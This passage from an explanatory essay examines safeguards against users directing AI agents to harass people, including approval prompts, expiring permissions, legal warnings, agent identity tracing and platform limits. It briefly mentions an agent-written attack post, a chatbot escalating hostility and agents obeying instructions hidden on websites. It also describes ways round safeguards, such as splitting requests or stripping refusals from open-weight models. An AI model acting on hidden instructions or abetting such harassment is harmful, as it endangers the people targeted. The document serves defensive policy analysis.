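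People also stop reading prompts if they see too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of requests to take a single step, but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. When Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one of their prompts with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check its default, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, but neither point easily explains why they became less careful as they went on. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing an agent's work because of fatigue,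 time pressure or too much information.

An agent should therefore ask for approval rarely, and for the whole plan rather than each step. The information it shows the user also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each. Half of the actions broke the user's original instructions, often in a way that volunteers could detect only from earlier steps. For example, an agent might ask to send an auditor an ordinary-looking file after filling it with data the user wanted kept private.

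| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

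The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the fuller prompts clearly did better than the short description. They also took about twice as long to answer.

A prompt of this kind could help with jobs that look harmless individually. It might read, "This will be the twelfth message to the same person this month, and he has not replied." But the volunteers were trying to catch harmful actions, and the employee wants the agent to carry one out. He may understand the prompt and still click "yes". Confirmation stops only people who have doubts, although it also makes it harder for the rest to claim later that they didn't know what the agent was doing.

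If a user has no doubts, the agent needs rules that he cannot override. Claude Code's automatic check never approves some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to outsiders, but the user can still switch to another mode or run the command himself. A rule against publishing someone's home address would need to block both workarounds.

Well-placed questions from an agent don't have to slow ordinary users down. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work partway through a long task cut completion time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it. But if the agent asked a question before every email to a named person, people would soon click through them all. It could ask only about messages that contain accusations or private information, and about repeated messages to someone who doesn't answer. It would still question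 some people who have a good reason to persist, such as a tenant trying to get a deposit back.

### Permission that runs out

If an agent's permission expired unless its user renewed it, a campaign he had forgotten about would stop rather than continue after he had calmed down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends time-limited credentials for agents. It also says organisations need clear policies on whether an agent needs new authorisation when it runs beyond the session in which a user started it. These proposals address security and accountability rather than anger, but the same mechanism would work for both purposes.

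In the earlier example, an employee has an agent send 20 hostile messages in a month, with an invented 10% chance that he gives up at each decision. With a single order, the chance that all 20 go out is 90%. If he had to renew his permission every week, he would face four decisions, and the chance would fall to 66%. Renewal before every message would lower it to 12%, but nobody would want an agent that asked so often. Weekly renewal is a compromise, but it could still interrupt ordinary tasks, such as paying invoices while the user is on holiday.

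Expiry doesn't stop a job that takes only 20 minutes. To delay a job that short, the agent would have to hold the first hostile message for several hours, much as a waiting period delays a gun sale. Someone who urgently needs to warn others about a violent man would need a way around the delay, but an angry user could lie to get the same exemption.

### Calming the user or bringing in someone else

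An AI system that hears about a grudge could try to weaken it. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies mentioned the other person in a quarrel, and that person's point of view, less often than other replies. Asking the employee how the meeting might have looked to his manager could therefore restore some of the restraint that flattery removes.

Li and Shih's experiment on workplace anger is encouraging, but a trial with a comparison group was less so. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports on 258 people who had a specific problem with their partner. About half discussed it with a chatbot instructed to act as a relationship therapist. The others wrote about a recent disagreement, including how a neutral third party would see it. Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, and on most measures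 they did not differ significantly. Since nobody went without help, the chatbot may be as good as the writing exercise, or both groups may simply have improved with time.

Vowels and colleagues also excluded people who reported suicidal thoughts, domestic violence or frequent emotional abuse. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed many of the people for whom a failure by the chatbot would matter most. Even among the remaining participants, the chatbot did not consistently recognise possible safety concerns.

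No trial seems to have tested whether an AI system can dissuade someone planning revenge. UC Irvine has registered a trial in which parents and children use a chatbot during arguments, which is closer to a live dispute but still far from a planned attack. A chatbot can also make an argument worse. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes research in which ChatGPT returned verbal hostility and eventually became more hostile than the person it was answering.

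Programmes without AI have a longer record. *Differential Effects of Decisional and Emotional Forgiveness* reports that the REACH forgiveness programme worked in at least 25 randomised trials with groups. Another trial tested a short REACH workbook on 4,598 people in five countries. A workbook needs no group leader, so an AI system could plausibly guide someone through one. *Do Forgiveness Campaign Activities Improve Forgiveness, Mental Health, and Flourishing?* reports that the general tendency to forgive rose by about 0.3 standard deviations among 2,878 people followed through a campaign in Colombia. That study had no comparison group, so other events could explain the change.

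These studies measured forgiveness, not whether people took revenge less often. Research on anger treatment addresses behaviour more directly. *A systematic review of neural, cognitive, and clinical studies of anger* concludes that cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question the beliefs behind their reactions, can reduce anger and the behaviour that comes with it. There is less evidence for online versions. According to *The added value of an internet-based intervention for treatment of aggression*, Dutch clinics used one for over ten years before anyone evaluated it.

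All these programmes depend on people taking part, and someone who enjoys his grudge may refuse. Such programmes could also harm people with good reason to be angry. A system that encouraged a woman to forgive her violent husband could keep her in danger.

Sometimes the system should bring in another person. OpenAI already alerts some parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and it has announced a trusted-contact feature for adults. The employee could name his sister, who might talk him down in a way software couldn't. But he might name no one, or a friend who shares his grudge. Like police referrals, such alerts could also discourage people from confiding in the system.

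### Warning people that an act is illegal

A warning can make people think about punishment just before they act. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* describes a controlled experiment with 528 men aged 18 to 32. They had tried to enter a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Some went straight to its landing page, while others first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal.

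| What the men saw | Share who still tried to enter |
|---|---|
| No warning | 60% |
| Text warning | 43% |
| Text warning with an animation | 38% |

The text warning cut attempts by more than a quarter. Because the experiment assigned men at random and recorded their behaviour, it provides some of the best evidence for any safeguard in this section. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, calls such warnings "Effective" based on more than one study. But the experiment does not show whether the men who turned back went to another site, and looking for pornography is very different from pursuing an enemy.

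An agent could tell the employee that repeated threats are a crime and that the company keeps a record of his instructions. The warning would delay honest users by a few seconds, but it might prompt a determined user to look for a system that keeps no records.

### Cheap attacks for hire

The market for "booter" services gives some idea of how people respond when a cheap way to harm someone becomes riskier or harder to buy. For $10 to $20 a month, a booter floods a chosen target with internet traffic until it goes offline. The customer needs almost no skill and never meets the victim. Most victims seem to be home users, probably people who play online games, so many attacks may stem from minor grudges.

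From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that told people searching for booters, services that sell denial-of-service attacks, that the attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, where the adverts did not run. On an index of attacks, the British growth trend fell from 3.2 before the campaign to −0.1 during it, while the American trend rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British attacks stayed flat until August, then jumped and began to grow again.

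This is good evidence for such a cheap measure, but it compares only two countries. A British court also sentenced a 19-year-old over a large booter called vDOS just as the adverts began. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on Britain fell by about 20% for three weeks after the sentencing, so it may explain part of the early change, though not six months without growth.

They also estimated the effects of five other events on attacks worldwide.

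| Event | Estimated change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences the vDOS offender, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, with other police action, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
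| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Customers evidently did not all switch to another booter at once, but none of the effects lasted much beyond three months. After police closed Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for a few weeks, probably in retaliation against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that attacks fell by 20 to 40% for about six weeks after police closed a group of booters in December 2022, but that a similar operation in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect.

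Payment firms may have done more to discourage individual customers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the others may have found another booter, and vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. Still, having to pay in a slightly less convenient way seems to have put off many people who had already paid for attacks.

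### Linking an agent to a person

If an agent sends the manager abusive messages, he can't see who is behind them. The AI company can see which account gave the instructions, but may not know that the messages reached an unwilling recipient. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link the messages to the account.

Suppose the manager reports the messages to the police. They write a reply containing a made-up reference number, which the agent passes to its AI model. The police then ask the AI company to search its records from those few minutes for the number, which leads to the employee's account. If he uses software that removes such markers, investigators can instead search for the reply's unusual combination of topic and tone, which the agent has to understand to respond. Both methods worked well in tests. However, an agent that never reads replies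 gives investigators nothing to trace, and they may have to ask several companies before they find the right one.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader system that includes "identity binding", which means checking who someone is and linking that identity to an agent, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when the law requires. Each running copy of an agent would also have its own ID, which could cover any helper agents it creates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such IDs as a basic control, along with records of everything an agent does. Behaviour is a poor substitute for an ID because, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, an agent can act differently each time it gets the same instruction.

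IDs and records could make the employee more afraid of being caught, provided he knows about them before he gives his orders. There is no direct evidence yet that agent IDs deter anyone.

The main drawback of identity checks is the loss of privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that leaks could expose users and that a loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. A woman hiding from a violent former partner would be especially at risk if someone stole the records. It therefore makes sense to require identity checks for tools that can do a lot of harm, such as mass messaging, automated phone calls and payments, but not for every conversation. Offenders could still steal an ID or use services that don't require one.

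Records also matter little if nobody has to answer for what they show. The person who claimed to run the agent that wrote the post attacking Scott Shambaugh said they had never asked for it. *Risks and Controls* suggests assigning responsibility in advance, for example to a system's owner, instead of searching afterwards for whoever made the crucial decision. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents act through legal entities and sign each action with a digital key that investigators can trace to a human. Under either rule, the employee would gain nothing by keeping his instructions vague.

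Strict liability for users would be unfair to someone whose agent obeyed malicious instructions hidden on a website. Courts could consider whether the user had taken reasonable precautions. Making AI companies liable as well would give them a reason to build in pauses and keep records, but it could also make their systems refuse to help with legitimate complaints.

### When no company is watching

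If the employee runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no AI company can suspend him, keep records of his instructions or make him confirm them. He can also remove the model's warnings and refusals. Chocron and colleagues' method does not cover such agents, because it relies on a company's records.

But the agent still needs other people's services to reach his manager. An email provider can limit how many messages a new account sends to strangers, and a social network can remove a false profile. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, could check why someone wants a home address. A bank can delay a first payment to a new recipient, and a weapon seller can require the buyer to show identification and collect the weapon in person. They can all do this without knowing whether a person or an AI agent made the request.

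Chan and colleagues also suggest that online services deal with agents through separate "agent channels". A service could then slow or block agents during an attack without locking out its human users. Some agents will pass for humans, so this would work best if services also limited suspicious activity on their ordinary websites.

The booter market provides the closest evidence that payment firms and platforms can reduce online harm. Grok's image-making also fell after X began charging for it, which suggests the same. For weapons, the best guide is the research on gun laws. The case for stricter data brokers rests mostly on an analogy with means restriction, and it is weaker where an address is already easy to find elsewhere.

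These controls would inconvenience people who are looking for a lost relative, send newsletters or have no standard identification. They can also fail if one careless business sells what the others withhold. They are still the most important technical safeguards against open-weight agents, because the user cannot switch them off.

### Threat-assessment teams

A threat-assessment team can deal with the grudge itself, whatever tool the person might use. NCITE's *A directory of threat assessment models* (2024) describes threat assessment as identifying, assessing and managing threats of targeted violence after someone shows warning behaviours. There are many models and no single guidebook, but a team typically gathers what teachers, colleagues, relatives or police know about a person, judges how serious the threat is, and arranges support or supervision.

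The most evidence on threat assessment comes from schools. Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, reports that violence followed in about 10% of cases in two recent studies, each covering thousands of school threat assessments. Smaller studies put the share at 2.5% and 17%. In one of the large studies, 57 of 234 attempts were averted, and seven of the others caused serious injury. Most attempts caused minor injuries or none, so they probably did not resemble mass shootings.

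About 30% of the threats that the teams called very serious led to an attempt, compared with 7 or 8% of those they called transient, such as a remark made in anger. These figures do not show that the teams reduced violence, because nobody knows how many of these students would have attacked without an assessment.

The evidence is stronger on how schools treat students. In a randomised trial, students in schools with threat assessment teams were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to receive a long suspension. However, a 2025 survey of 121 Californian high schools found that greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions. An assessment is usually much milder than a police referral, since police took action in fewer than 2% of cases in two large studies. Students still face consequences, though, with 43% of those assessed in Virginia and 26% in Florida receiving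 an out-of-school suspension.

Teams can also miss the danger. In 2013, a Colorado student killed another student and himself after a team had rated him a low-level risk. The team had not considered all the available information, and its safety plan had too little follow-up. Teams also rely on someone to report a concern.

### One request, layer by layer

A man whose partner has left him tells an AI agent to ruin her life. It refuses, acknowledges that he is hurt and asks whether there is someone he can call. He then breaks the request into smaller jobs, asking it to find where she lives now, write to her employer and set up some new accounts. A check on the whole series detects that every job concerns the same woman and prompts him to confirm their combined effect. If he confirms, a fixed rule still blocks the agent from publishing her address. The agent stops sending any messages after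 a week unless he renews his permission. If she reports the messages, investigators can try to trace them to his account.

He may instead turn to an open-weight agent, which changes what each safeguard can do.

| Safeguard | Agent run by a company | Open-weight agent on his own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and a calming reply | Likely if he states his aim | He can remove them |
| Confirmation, fixed rules and expiring permission | Possible | He can remove them |
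| Activity records | Linked to his account | Only at the services the agent uses |
| Limits by email providers, platforms, data brokers and banks | Still work | Still work |
| Friends, threat-assessment teams and police | Can act if someone tells them | Can act if someone tells them |

Several weak safeguards can together stop many people, though perhaps fewer than simple multiplication suggests. If five safeguards each stopped 30% of the people who reached them, and worked independently, only 17% of people would get past all five. But suppose half of the people are wavering and half are determined, and each safeguard stops 50% of the wavering people who reach it and only 10% of the determined ones. The first safeguard still stops 30% of everyone, but 31% get past all five, and about 95% of those are determined. Another prompt or calming message would do little to stop them. The woman's best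 protection would then be measures that work even if he never changes his mind, such as a platform that closes his accounts or a police officer who takes her report seriously.
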